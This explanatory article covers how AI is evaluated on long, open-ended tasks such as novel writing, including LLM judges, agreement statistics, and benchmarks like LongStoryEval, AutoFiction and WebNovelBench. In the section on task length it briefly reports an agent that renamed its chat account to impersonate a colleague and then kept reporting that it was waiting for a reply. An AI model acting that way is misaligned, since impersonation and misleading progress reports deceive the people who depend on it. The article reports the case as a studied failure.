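# Evaluating AI on Long Open-Ended Tasks, and Why They Resist Automated Scoring

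## What makes a task long and open-ended, and how such work is scored

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. To measure how well a model does something, evaluators usually run a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for turning the model's answers into a number. Most benchmarks resemble school exams, with short questions and known answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that about 81% relied at least partly on exact matching, which means comparing the model's answer with a stored correct one.

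Much of the work that people would like to give these systems takes a long time, has no single right result, and makes sense only as a whole. Examples include writing a novel, carrying out a research project, and keeping up a role through a hundred exchanges of conversation. Models do much of this work as agents, which means that they repeatedly choose an action, receive the result, and choose again. The software around the model, which gives it tools, files, memory and a sequence of steps, is called a scaffold (or harness). An agent consists of both the model and the scaffold, so its score measures the two together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

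### Length and open-endedness are separate properties

A long-horizon task needs many dependent steps, so that early choices constrain later ones. The dependence matters more than the number of steps. A mistake in translating one of ten thousand unrelated sentences spoils only that sentence, while a wrong figure on the first page of a tax return carries over into later pages. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) likewise attributes the difficulty to keeping progress coherent across interdependent actions, not to any single action.

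*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires. The paper distinguishes this from two other properties often called by the same name: the model's context length, which is the amount of text it can take in at once, and the whole system's long-term memory. A model with a short context can get through a very long task if its scaffold keeps good summaries.

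No single count marks a task as long, according to Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They list several possible units, including turns, words processed, hours and changes made to outside systems. They also distinguish the length a task requires from the length of a particular attempt, because repeated failures can stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty. One of their cases shows that the raw count may convey little about a run. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. Those two early actions settled the outcome, but the agent spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

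An open-ended task has many acceptable results and no answer key that settles which are good. Programmers can solve most programming exercises in many ways, but an exercise is not open-ended if a set of tests determines which programs are correct. The official guidance in NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes open-ended evaluations as those with many possible correct responses, typically where objective grading criteria are hard to define. NAAIMES is an international network for the science of AI evaluation, with nine countries and the European Union as members.

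Either property can occur without the other. A mathematical proof in a language that a computer can check may run to thousands of lines, each depending on earlier ones, but the task is not open-ended, because a program can accept or reject any of the many possible proofs. A limerick is only five lines long, but there is no definitive test of whether it is good. A novel has both properties, since events in the second chapter constrain the thirtieth and no procedure can determine whether the book succeeds. Much practical work falls in between. A change to a piece of software must pass its tests, which is a closed question, and must also suit the people who will maintain it, which is a much more open one.

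Research on long tasks and research on open-ended evaluation both tend to leave out tasks that are long and open-ended at once. Chen and colleagues define a task as having a checkable completion criterion, which excludes writing a novel. NAAIMES covers open-ended evaluation but excludes long-horizon work by agents, on the ground that it raises further problems of method.

### The ways of scoring

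Automated scoring means any scoring done without a human reading the work. The cheapest and strictest form is the programmatic test, which is code that inspects the result and returns pass or fail. For software, the evaluator runs the new program on prepared inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. For an agent that books flights, the test checks the airline's database for a reservation, because the agent saying it booked the flight doesn't prove that it did. People must write the tests, which can take an expert hours or days per task, but each run afterwards costs next to nothing and the same work always gets the same result. Programmatic tests are brittle, however, and can fail correct work. Anthropic describes tasks that asked for a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests checked one particular folder, so an agent could fail despite writing a correct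 script.

Text statistics are numbers that a program computes from the words in a text. Some, such as BLEU and ROUGE, long used in translation and summarising, count how many words and short phrases a text shares with a reference version. Others, such as average sentence length, variety of vocabulary, the share of dialogue, and how often a phrase recurs, need no reference. All of them run in seconds on a whole book and cost almost nothing. But a good paraphrase scores low on BLEU and ROUGE because it shares few words with the reference, and a new novel has no reference to compare it with. The evaluator therefore has to argue separately that the counted feature is related to quality.

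Human rating is the method that the others are meant to replace. The evaluator recruits readers, who may be experts or paid members of the public, gives them instructions, and asks them to score each work on a scale or choose between two works. The expense comes from reading time, so it grows with the length of the work. At 250 words a minute, a novel of 100,000 words takes nearly seven hours to read. At $60 an hour, one reading costs $400, and three readers for each of 47 novels would cost $56,400.

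A rubric is a written list of criteria. A human rater or a model scores each criterion separately, and the scores are then combined, either as a weighted sum or by requiring the work to meet every criterion. Some rubrics are long lists of small facts. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested graders on 48 biology questions, each with its own list of 1 to 22 items. Specialists need a lot of time to write a good list, but they write it only once. For stories, Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, prefer measures of individual attributes to one general benchmark of narrative quality. Separate measures are easier to interpret, but they leave open how to combine the attributes, and a criterion that looks harmless may favor weaker work. No More Marking's *How to write a good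 rubric (for humans and AI)* explains how this happens with factual errors in school essays. Pupils who write longer, more ambitious essays have more chances to get something wrong, so a rubric that subtracts a point per error can rank an ambitious essay below a timid one.

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to grade work or to choose the better of two works. To grade a work, the evaluator puts the instructions, the criteria and the work into a prompt, and the model returns a number, often with a short justification. In a pairwise comparison, the prompt contains two works and the model picks the better one. Choosing between two stories is easier for many judges, including humans, than deciding whether one deserves a six or a seven. But the number of pairs grows quickly (47 essays make 1,081 pairs), so evaluators usually compare a sample of pairs and estimate a ranking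 from the wins and losses. A ranking also doesn't establish whether the top work is good.

LLM judges are attractive because they are cheap. Dev and colleagues compared the cost of having a person and a model grade 47 school essays. A person with no special expertise in writing needed about five hours, at a cost of $300. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, could grade the same number in ten seconds for about $0.19. The gap would also be wide for novels, although the model's cost, like the person's, rises with the length of the text. A model that reads only part of a book at a time also needs a further procedure for judging the whole.

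Finally, an evaluator can wait for a real outcome, such as whether maintainers accept a change to their software, a client pays for a project, or readers buy a novel. The people making these decisions have something at stake, so their verdicts carry more weight than a rater's score, and the evaluator may not have to pay them. The main drawbacks are delay (months, for a book) and noise from causes outside the work. A book's sales also depend on its cover, its publicity and the author's name, and an editor may reject a good manuscript because the publisher already has a similar one. The evaluator also can't easily repeat the test, since a book comes out only once.

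### Reliability and construct validity

Under any scoring method, a score can lack reliability or construct validity. Reliability is consistency: the same work should receive about the same score when the same judge, or an equally qualified one, scores it again. Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A "construct" is social scientists' term for something, such as intelligence or skill at storytelling, that nobody can measure directly the way we measure height. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) link each concept to a kind of error. Random error, which varies from one scoring to the next, damages reliability, while systematic error, which pushes scores in the same direction each time, damages validity. Averaging over many scorings reduces random error but not systematic error.

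A score can be reliable without being valid. An LLM judge that responded mostly to length would give a novel much the same score each time, but that score would mostly reflect the novel's length rather than its quality, even though the judge's output would look like literary criticism.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns the distinction into a test with two conditions. A judge's verdict on a work should stay the same after an edit that doesn't affect the quality being judged, and it should change after a small edit that does. In a detective novel, reformatting the chapter headings would be harmless, but cutting the one scene that explains the murder would do damage. S is the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and R is the share of edits affecting quality that change it. A judge that gives every book seven out of ten has S = 1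 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both judges are useless and both average 0.5, so an evaluator needs to see S and R separately. High consistency alone is weak evidence that a judge is good, because a judge that never changes its verdict is perfectly consistent.

The known biases of LLM judges are mostly systematic errors of this sort:

- Order bias is the tendency to favour a work because of its position in the prompt, for instance because it comes first.
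- Length bias is the tendency to favour the longer of two works even when the extra text adds nothing (a few judges lean towards the shorter).
- Self-preference is the tendency to favour text written by the judge itself, or by a model of the same family, over text from other sources.

Evaluators can largely cancel a judge's position bias by running each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time. A judge's bias toward longer works or its own text is harder to remove, because longer works are sometimes better and the judge's own text may be the stronger of the pair.

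Validity can also suffer before scoring begins. NAAIMES warns that a decision to automate scoring creates pressure to test whatever machines can readily score instead of the ability the evaluator cares about.

### Measuring agreement between judges

Inter-rater agreement is how closely independent judges of the same work agree. The simplest measure of it is percentage agreement, the share of works on which two judges reach the same verdict. This measure makes judges look more consistent than they are when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two judges each pass 80% of works and agree on 74% of them. For 100 works, the verdicts must then be divided as follows:

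| | Judge B passes | Judge B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A passes | 67 | 13 | 80 |
| Judge A fails | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Agreement of 74% sounds respectable. But two judges who handed out passes at random, each at a rate of 80%, would both pass a given work with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. They would agree on 68% of works without reading a line. Cohen's kappa is the agreement that remains after subtracting what chance would produce, as a share of the most that could remain:

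kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.06 / 0.32, or about 0.19, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows that each judge fails 20 works, but only 7 works are failed by both. A third judge who passed everything would agree with Judge A on 80% of works, more often than Judge B does, but would have a kappa of 0.

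When judges give scores or rankings instead of a pass or a fail, the usual measure of agreement is rank correlation, which measures how similarly two judges order the works. It ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones, with 0 meaning no relation. Kendall's tau takes the number of pairs of works that both judges put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. If one judge ranks four stories A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D, they agree on five of the six pairs and differ on one, so tau is 4/6, or 0.67. Spearman's rho is based on the difference between each story's two positions and gives 0.8 for the same rankings, which is a reason not to compare a tau from one study with a rho from another. Neither measure reflects how generous a judge is, so a judge who gives every story three points more than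 a colleague does still has a perfect rank correlation with that colleague.

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so evaluators usually check an automated judge by having people score a representative sample of the works and measuring how closely the judge agrees with them. Whether that agreement is good depends on how closely people agree with one another. For example, a judge might pick the same story as a human reader in 75% of pairs. If two human readers also agree on 75% of pairs, the judge is about as good a stand-in for a reader as another reader would be. If they agree on 95%, the judge is a poor stand-in, because it disagrees with a reader on 25% of pairs and another reader would disagree on only 5%.

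Human scores are an imperfect standard for checking an automated judge. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that such checks assume the human scores are sound, and that many studies give their raters vague criteria or none. This can lower agreement between raters, and clearer instructions should then raise it. Agreement can also be low because competent readers want different things from a story, and instructions will not change that unless they tell readers what to like. Anthropic advises developers that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a good task, and that a task that fails this standard needs refining. This is sensible for software repair, but applying it strictly to fiction would rule out most tasks. Anthropic accepts in the same guide that experts may disagree about whether a piece of research is comprehensive. Some evaluators handle disagreement by taking the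 majority verdict of a panel. A judge can match that majority more often than it matches any single reader, so a figure for agreement with humans means little unless it is clear which comparison was used.

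## Predicting how readers will rate a whole novel

Paying people to read hundreds of novels is too expensive for most evaluators, but readers already rate novels for free. On Goodreads, the largest book-review website, they give a book one to five stars and can add a written review. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (Yang and Jin, 2025) uses these ratings to build LongStoryEval, a benchmark of 600 novels. An LLM judge scores each novel, and the benchmark measures how closely the judge's ranking matches the ranking by readers' average ratings.

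The novels average 121,000 tokens, and the longest has 397,000. A token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes, is about three-quarters of an English word, so the average novel has roughly 90,000 words. The earlier collections of rated stories that Yang and Jin list have average lengths of 79 to 2,500 tokens. The novels come with about 340,000 reviews, more than 560 per book.

### Why the books had to be new

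A model's training data probably contains a great deal about any famous novel, including what critics thought of it. If the model gives *Middlemarch* five stars, it may be recalling the book's reputation instead of judging the book, a problem evaluators call contamination. All 600 novels in the study came out between 2024 and January 2025, after the general-purpose models' training data ended in late 2023.

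Even when a book is new, a model may know how readers received the author's earlier work. One of the novels, *Reckless*, is the second in a series. Models can also recognise writers. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models of late 2026, named the author of all 34 stories whose authors had at least 10,000 Goodreads ratings. For authors with no Goodreads profile, it succeeded 4% of the time. A current judge could therefore guess the rating of a popular author's new book from the ratings of their earlier ones.

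The protection is also temporary, because models built since 2025 may have been trained on the 600 books and their reviews. Yang and Jin prepared a second version of the test set for future models, with the names of characters and places replaced. This makes a book harder to recognize, but any excerpts would still be in the author's style.

### Three ways to score a book too long to judge at once

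Yang and Jin gave two 2024 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2.5, whole novels short enough to fit within 128,000 tokens and asked for a score. Both models wrote generic criticism, and their scores had almost no relation to readers' ratings (Kendall's tau was 0.055 and 0.048). The study therefore compared three indirect methods.

The first method scores each chapter and uses the mean as the book's score. The model reads one chapter at a time, along with a summary of the plot so far. It reads every page, but the mean gives every chapter equal weight. Suppose a detective novel has thirty chapters, and the solution in the last one makes no sense. Cutting that chapter's score from four stars to one lowers the book's score by only 0.1 stars. The method also can't revise an early chapter's score when a later chapter changes what the early one meant.

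In the second method, the model receives its previous review and scores after each chapter and updates them, much as a reader's opinion develops. The first assessment tended to persist. A model that rated the opening highly barely changed its assessment when later chapters had problems, and the same happened in reverse. Errors also accumulated over many updates, and weaker models had trouble following a chapter while revising a review.

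The third method condenses the book first. The model works through the chapters, updating a plot summary of up to 1,000 words and short accounts of the main characters. A judge then scores the summary together with a few representative excerpts of the prose. The judge sees the whole story at once but has little evidence about pacing, dialogue or the quality of most sentences.

Summaries are much cheaper because the model reads each book once and can then score the short version repeatedly. Scoring the 150 novels in the test set five times with GPT-4o cost $94 by summary, $416 by chapter averages and $499 by running judgement. Paying one person to read a single novel would cost about $400.

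### How closely the scores followed readers' ratings

The table gives Kendall's tau between each model's overall scores and readers' average ratings on the 150 test novels.

| Judge | Chapter averages | Running judgement | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.152 | 0.109 | 0.134 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.097 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.138 | 0.099 | 0.130 |
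| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.116 | 0.067 | 0.124 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| NovelCritique 8B | – | – | 0.277 |

If there are no ties, the share of pairs of books that a judge puts in the right order is (1 + tau) / 2. GPT-4o's best tau was 0.152, so it put about 58% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for random guessing. NovelCritique, which Yang and Jin trained for this purpose, got about 64%.

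Small differences in the table mean little. If a judge's scores were unrelated to the ratings, taus from tests on 150 books would still vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.055. The gap between GPT-4o's chapter averages and its summaries is only 0.018. But the running judgement comes last for all six general-purpose models, which is better evidence against it than any single gap.

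Tau also penalizes a judge as much for misordering two novels whose ratings differ by 0.02 stars as for misordering two that differ by a star and a half, even though the order of the first pair matters little.

GPT-4o and other closed models were also inconsistent, giving noticeably different scores to the same book on different runs, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output. Yang and Jin report that this is less of a problem with short stories and suspect that long inputs let the model focus on different details each time. They averaged five runs, so the taus for these models are based on steadier scores than a single run would give. Many of the models also had a systematic tendency to dwell on a book's strengths, which averaging did not correct. When the researchers asked for both strengths and weaknesses, the models became too critical.

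Readers gave the novel *Remedial Magic* an average of 2.9 stars and *Mind Games* 4.35, a difference of nearly one and a half stars. GPT-4o rated their plots 3.5 and 4.0, only half a star apart.

### Which criteria predicted the ratings

Yang and Jin based their criteria on what readers discuss in reviews. They used language models to extract more than 1,000 aspects, then grouped these under eight headings. Each judge scored a book on all eight. The next table shows how well each score alone predicted the book's average rating.

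| Criterion | GPT-4o, chapter averages | GPT-4o, summary | NovelCritique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot and structure | 0.143 | 0.153 | 0.271 |
| Characters | 0.167 | 0.178 | 0.270 |
| Writing and language | 0.102 | 0.045 | 0.241 |
| World-building and setting | 0.079 | 0.050 | 0.183 |
| Themes | 0.104 | 0.072 | 0.243 |
| Emotional impact | 0.097 | 0.126 | 0.278 |
| Enjoyment and engagement | 0.091 | 0.118 | 0.211 |
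| Fulfilment of expectations | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.255 |

The paper concludes that, among the more objective criteria, plot and characters influence ratings most, and writing and world-building least, probably because most published novels are similar in those last two respects. But a criterion may also appear to have little influence because the judge is bad at assessing it. GPT-4o's writing score predicts ratings less accurately when the model sees only a summary and excerpts, as one would expect if the missing prose mattered. NovelCritique's writing score, however, predicts ratings nearly as well as its plot score. That result is also inconclusive, because NovelCritique never received separate ratings for each criterion, and its general assessment of a book may affect all eight scores.

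### Training a judge on readers' reviews

NovelCritique is a small model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Yang and Jin built it by training Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta, on 176,000 reviews of the 450 novels outside the test set. For each review, the model received the book's details, a summary and excerpts, and learned to produce the reader's comments on each criterion, an overall assessment and the star rating.

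Two corrections came first. People with strong opinions are more likely to write reviews: of those who gave a book one star, 31% also wrote something, against 17% of those who gave three. The researchers dropped reviews until the mix of stars for each book matched its ratings as a whole. They also adjusted for strict and generous readers:

adjusted rating = (rating − reader's mean) / reader's standard deviation × site's standard deviation + site's mean

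Suppose a reader's ratings average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, while ratings across the site average 4.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0. Four stars from that reader is one standard deviation below their average, so it becomes three stars, which is one standard deviation below the site's average. Removing either correction made the model worse.

NovelCritique's tau of 0.277 is about twice GPT-4o's on the same kind of input. Even so, an editor who used it to choose between two manuscripts would pick the one readers liked less about 36% of the time. The survey by Liu and colleagues discusses NovelCritique alongside a less encouraging 2025 study, in which Deering and Penn found no advantage in fine-tuning a model on human ratings of stories.

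It is also unclear what NovelCritique learned. Its review of *Remedial Magic* describes the story as "overly long and repetitive", although the model had seen only a summary and some excerpts. Its comments on the plot of *Mind Games* only retell the plot, followed by a rating of 4.5 stars. Both scores were in the right direction. The model may have learned which kinds of book Goodreads users like and what they tend to say about them, which would raise tau without much literary judgement. To test this, researchers could train a second model on titles, genres and premises alone and compare its tau with NovelCritique's 0.277.

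### Whether the judge has understood the novel

An AI judge can disagree with readers because it judges quality differently or because it has failed to follow the book. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) gave reason to suspect that GPT-4o had the second problem. Models had to tell true claims about a novel from false ones, which human readers did easily. GPT-4o scored highest of the ten models, with 55.8% of pairs right. The models often gave inaccurate explanations even for claims they had labelled correctly.

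*Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2025) tested how models' understanding changes with the length of a novel. The researchers gave seven models from early 2025 three tasks on forty public-domain novels, ranging from under 32,000 tokens to over 128,000: summarise the book in one sentence per chapter, give the last known location of every character, and estimate how much time passes in the story. Human answers for whole novels would have been too expensive, so the researchers had each model do the tasks one chapter at a time, combined the results, and compared them with the same model's answers from the whole book. A score of 1 means the two match completely.

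The researchers conclude that none of the seven models kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, about half the length of an average LongStoryEval novel. The decline varied by model and task. Summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.80 for the shortest novels and 0.82 for the longest, while those by Google's much smaller Gemma 3 fell from 0.72 to 0.16 once novels passed 64,000 tokens. All the models did worse at keeping track of characters, where GPT-4.1's score peaked at 0.27 and dropped to 0.09 for the longest novels.

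The benchmark compares a model only with itself, so it measures consistency rather than accuracy. A model that misreads a chapter the same way both times loses no points. The low scores for locations, even on short novels, may also come partly from the chapter-by-chapter answers, since a chapter read alone often doesn't establish where every character is.

For a later test, *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,124 factual questions about 103 novels, discarding any that a leading model could answer without the book. Most of the twelve models they tested still struggled with very long texts, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, was an exception. Models that could fit the whole book did better when given all of it than when given passages retrieved by a search. GPT-4o, which could barely predict readers' ratings, graded the answers very well when it had correct answers to compare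 against. On a sample of 100, its verdicts agreed with the researchers' own at a kappa of 0.92.

Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, tested even newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They matched each sentence in summaries of 150 novels to the chapters it described, then compared the models' summaries with those on Wikipedia. GPT-5.4 skipped 17% of chapters, fewer than the 22% skipped by the human writers. Most models gave more space to endings than people did, especially when they had the full text. A judge working from such a summary could give the ending too much weight. LongStoryEval builds its summaries chapter by chapter, which may reduce the problem.

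Given these results, we can't assume that a late-2026 model would fail at reading a novel in one pass as GPT-4o did. But better comprehension may not bring a judge's ratings much closer to readers' ratings, because people who understand a novel well still disagree about it.

### What an average rating measures

With hundreds of ratings per book, a Goodreads average is probably reliable, meaning that another few hundred similar readers would produce much the same number. Its construct validity as a measure of quality is more doubtful.

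Readers choose their books, so most people who rate a romance like romances, and most who rate the second book in a series liked the first. The reader whose review of *Reckless* appears in the paper already adored its characters. A sequel can therefore earn a higher average rating than the book before it without being better, because disappointed readers have stopped reading the series.

Genres may also differ in how generous their readers are. Yang and Jin adjusted for strict and generous readers in NovelCritique's training data but used the unadjusted averages for the test. If fans of historical fiction grade more harshly than fans of fantasy, a judge that learns this will score higher than one that treats the genres equally. Calculating tau within each genre would remove much of this effect, though with 150 test books each group would be small.

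Ratings also depend on what readers expect. A novel sold as a story about a magical college will disappoint some readers if the college hardly appears, and a different blurb could raise its rating with no change to the text. Reviewers also mention cover design and personal preferences, which a judge cannot find in the manuscript.

A judge that predicts what Goodreads users will think still has commercial value, because for a publisher or a recommendation system their opinion is close to what matters. The ratings are weaker evidence of whether a model can recognise good fiction. They would be even weaker for judging AI-written novels, because NovelCritique learned from published books that people had already chosen to read. Asking people to compare two works on the same terms, as LitBench does with short stories, avoids some of these problems, but with novels it again requires a lot of reading.

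## AI agents that write complete novels: the AutoFiction project

Chau Minh Pham, Yapei Chang and Mohit Iyyer run the AutoFiction project at the University of Maryland. It consists of software with which AI agents write whole novels, and a public website where people read the novels and comment on them. Newly generated novels have no existing reader reviews, so the project has to find readers itself. Its 2026 paper, *AutoFiction*, covers 41 books in various genres. The paper argues that existing tests of creative writing provide little evidence about whether a model can write a whole book, because they mostly use short pieces.

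### How the agents write a book

The agents are Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for programming. In the project's code release, the University of Maryland's *Autofiction*, each agent receives a prompt and a folder of files, then reads, searches and writes files on its own until the job is done. The most recent novels went through these stages:

1. **Premise.** A person writes it.
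2. **Outline.** Claude Opus 4.6 expands the premise into planning files, which typically include a specification for each chapter, a style guide and a continuity sheet.
3. **Parallel drafting.** Claude agents write the chapters at the same time, working from the planning files.
4. **Chapter reviews.** GPT-5.4 looks for faults in each chapter.
5. **Full-book review.** Claude assesses the manuscript as a whole.
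6. **Cross-chapter audit.** Claude checks the chapters against one another. It uses a text-search program to count recurring patterns in the prose, which is more accurate than estimating them from memory.
7. **Revision.** The software merges the findings and sorts them into a packet for each chapter. GPT-5.4 revises the structure and prose, and Claude revises the dialogue, because characters' voices benefit from having the same model that drafted them.

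The pipeline can then review the new version and revise it again. A typical 18-chapter novel with two rounds of review and revision takes about 200 agent jobs and costs roughly $120 to $250 in usage fees. If one job drafts each chapter, drafting takes 18 of those jobs, and nearly all the rest are reviews, audits and revisions.

People wrote premises, adjusted prompts, fixed bugs and restarted failed runs, but no human edited the text of any novel. The public archive of the books, AutoFiction-AI's *Artifacts*, also contains rescue files for a few novels that needed manual intervention, and records of extra revision passes that agents made on some finished books.

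Many of the 41 novels come from earlier versions of the pipeline that lacked some of these stages, so an average over them would not describe any single version. The average would also reflect both the model and its scaffold, since a different scaffold might produce a better or worse novel with Claude Opus 4.6. Both main models date from early 2026, and their makers have released stronger ones since.

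### What readers praised and faulted

The website collects reviews of whole books, comments on chapters, annotations on single paragraphs, and engagement signals such as reading time. According to *AutoFiction*, readers found interesting descriptions and concepts in the novels. They also found that the books often lacked long-range coherence and good prose, with repeated ideas, distracting details and weak dialogue.

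The review stages are supposed to catch both repetition and flat dialogue. Perhaps the readers who complained had mostly read books from earlier versions of the pipeline, or perhaps the reviewing agents missed the faults or noticed them and revised badly. Repeated ideas are harder to find than repeated phrases. A text search can find every use of "she let out a breath", but it will not reveal that chapters 4, 9 and 13 all center on somebody learning to forgive their father if each chapter words it differently.

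Parallel drafting probably makes this worse, because an agent writing chapter 9 cannot read a chapter 4 that another agent is still writing. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026), an agent writes one chapter at a time, using the full outline and an up-to-date record of the story's state. It can reread or search earlier chapters and correct them if it finds a contradiction. This takes longer, since every chapter has to wait for the one before. Drafting the same outlines both ways with the same model would show how much of the repetition comes from working in parallel.

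The archive would support another useful experiment, because for many books it preserves the manuscript before and after each round of revision. Researchers could give each reader one version, without saying which, and test whether the reviewing improves a novel in ways readers notice.

Each kind of feedback also misses some problems. Paragraph annotations work well for a clumsy sentence or a false line of dialogue, but less well for repetition, because the second paragraph may be fine except that a similar one appeared a hundred pages earlier. Chapter comments depend on how many people reach the chapter. If 100 people start an 18-chapter novel and a tenth of the remaining readers give up after each chapter, only about 17 will begin the last one. The opening then has about six times as many potential critics as the ending, and the critics of the ending are the people who liked the book enough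 to keep reading.

### Who the readers are, and what their reading time shows

AutoFiction's readers chose to visit a website that labels every book as AI-written. Presumably some are curious about the technology and inclined to be generous, while others come to find fault. The paper's summary of their feedback doesn't give their number or background, or compare the books with human-written novels. Weak dialogue and distracting details are common in people's first novels too. To find out whether they are more common here, the researchers would need the same readers to try some little-known human novels on the same site, preferably without labels. Leaving out the labels would conflict with the project's ethical position that anyone distributing AI-written novels should disclose their origin, but a study could get readers' consent beforehand and reveal the authorship afterwards.

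Measuring reading time takes no extra effort from readers, and it covers people who would never write a review. At 250 words a minute, a chapter of 5,500 words takes 22 minutes. If the site records four minutes, the reader skimmed or gave up, but if it records ninety, the reader may have been absorbed, confused, or away with the page open. Where people stop reading is more informative, particularly if many stop at the same point, but it doesn't show why they stopped. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes the same difficulty with AI-assisted books that have few ratings on Amazon, because people may not be reading them, may not like them, or both.

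Sales are a stronger signal than visits to a free website. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran an AI detector over the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels. Books with more than a quarter of their text flagged made up 20% of the sample and 12.1% of sales around launch. Their share of quarterly sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. The highest-earning one sold 80,431 copies.

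So books with a good deal of AI text can sell. But this is limited evidence about whether novels like AutoFiction's would, because a person may have planned and edited any of these books and written much of the text. None of the books disclosed whether it contained AI text, and their sales depended on much besides the writing.

### Placing models among 4,000 web novels

Lin, Zheng and Wang (2025), in *WebNovelBench*, scored models without human readers, giving each model a single score, its percentile among human authors. They collected more than 4,000 Chinese web novels, each with over 10,000 readers, and took ten consecutive chapters from each. A language model reduced every chapter to a synopsis listing the main characters, plot points and settings. The model under test then had to turn the synopsis back into a story.

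An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3, scored the human chapters and the models' versions from 1 to 5 on eight dimensions:

- use of literary devices
- richness of sensory detail
- balance among the characters
- distinctiveness of their dialogue
- consistency of characterisation
- fit between scenes and atmosphere
- fit with the period and place
- smoothness of transitions between scenes

To combine the scores, the researchers first standardised each one, subtracting the average for the human novels and dividing by their standard deviation. They then took a weighted sum:

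composite score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₈z₈

Here each z is a standardised score and each w its weight. The percentile is the share of human novels whose composite score is no higher. The weights came from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores along which the novels differ most. They range only from 0.115 to 0.138, so the composite is close to a plain average. This combination accounts for 75.6% of the variation in the eight scores. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the dimensions share a dominant quality factor. It could equally mean that the judge forms one general impression of a chapter and repeats it, with small changes, in all eight scores.

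The researchers tested 24 models from 2025 or earlier on 1,000 synopses from 100 of the novels. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored highest, and they concluded that the leading models had reached the level of top-tier web novels. As evidence that the scale measures quality, they showed that 25 winners of the Mao Dun Literature Prize, one of China's main awards for novels, scored in its high range. However, the judge may well have known these books and their reputation. Its scores barely changed when it rated a set of classics eleven times, which is good evidence of reliability but not of validity.

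The benchmark's task is smaller than its name suggests. Most models wrote between 800 and 1,200 words per synopsis, roughly 1% of a full-length novel. The synopsis supplied the characters and events, so the model did not have to invent a plot. Each chapter was a separate exercise, so the model also didn't have to stay consistent with earlier chapters or bring a story to a satisfying end. The task is open-ended but hardly long-horizon. A model could score in the highest percentile and still write an 18-chapter novel with all the faults that AutoFiction's readers described.

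The comparison with human authors is also uneven. The models' prompt listed the eight criteria a critic would use to score their writing, including the quantity of metaphors and the frequency of sights, sounds and smells. The human novelists wrote for their readers and didn't know their work would be scored this way.

### The narrative habits of AI fiction

Rewarding sensory description matters because AI models already write a lot of it. For *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) collected 10,272 published short stories by people, had a model infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The resulting collection has 61,608 stories, averaging just under 5,000 words. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five, then answered 304 questions about each story, such as how often it jumps in time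 or whether the narrator comments on its themes. The table shows some of the largest differences.

| Habit | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| Bodily sensations convey emotion | 81% | 38% |
| The story contains smell-based imagery | 82% | 57% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choices drive the resolution | 69% | 46% |
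| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
| The story refers to specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |

A classifier using 257 of these features, none of them about prose style, could tell AI stories from human ones with a macro-F1 of 93.2%. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms for each class, then averages the two classes. Five in every six stories were by AI, so a classifier that labeled every story "AI" would be right 83% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 45%. The researchers also had Gemini rewrite 278 of its own stories to remove clichés and purple prose. The classifier's macro-F1 on these fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%, so the habits that distinguish AI stories are not only in the wording.

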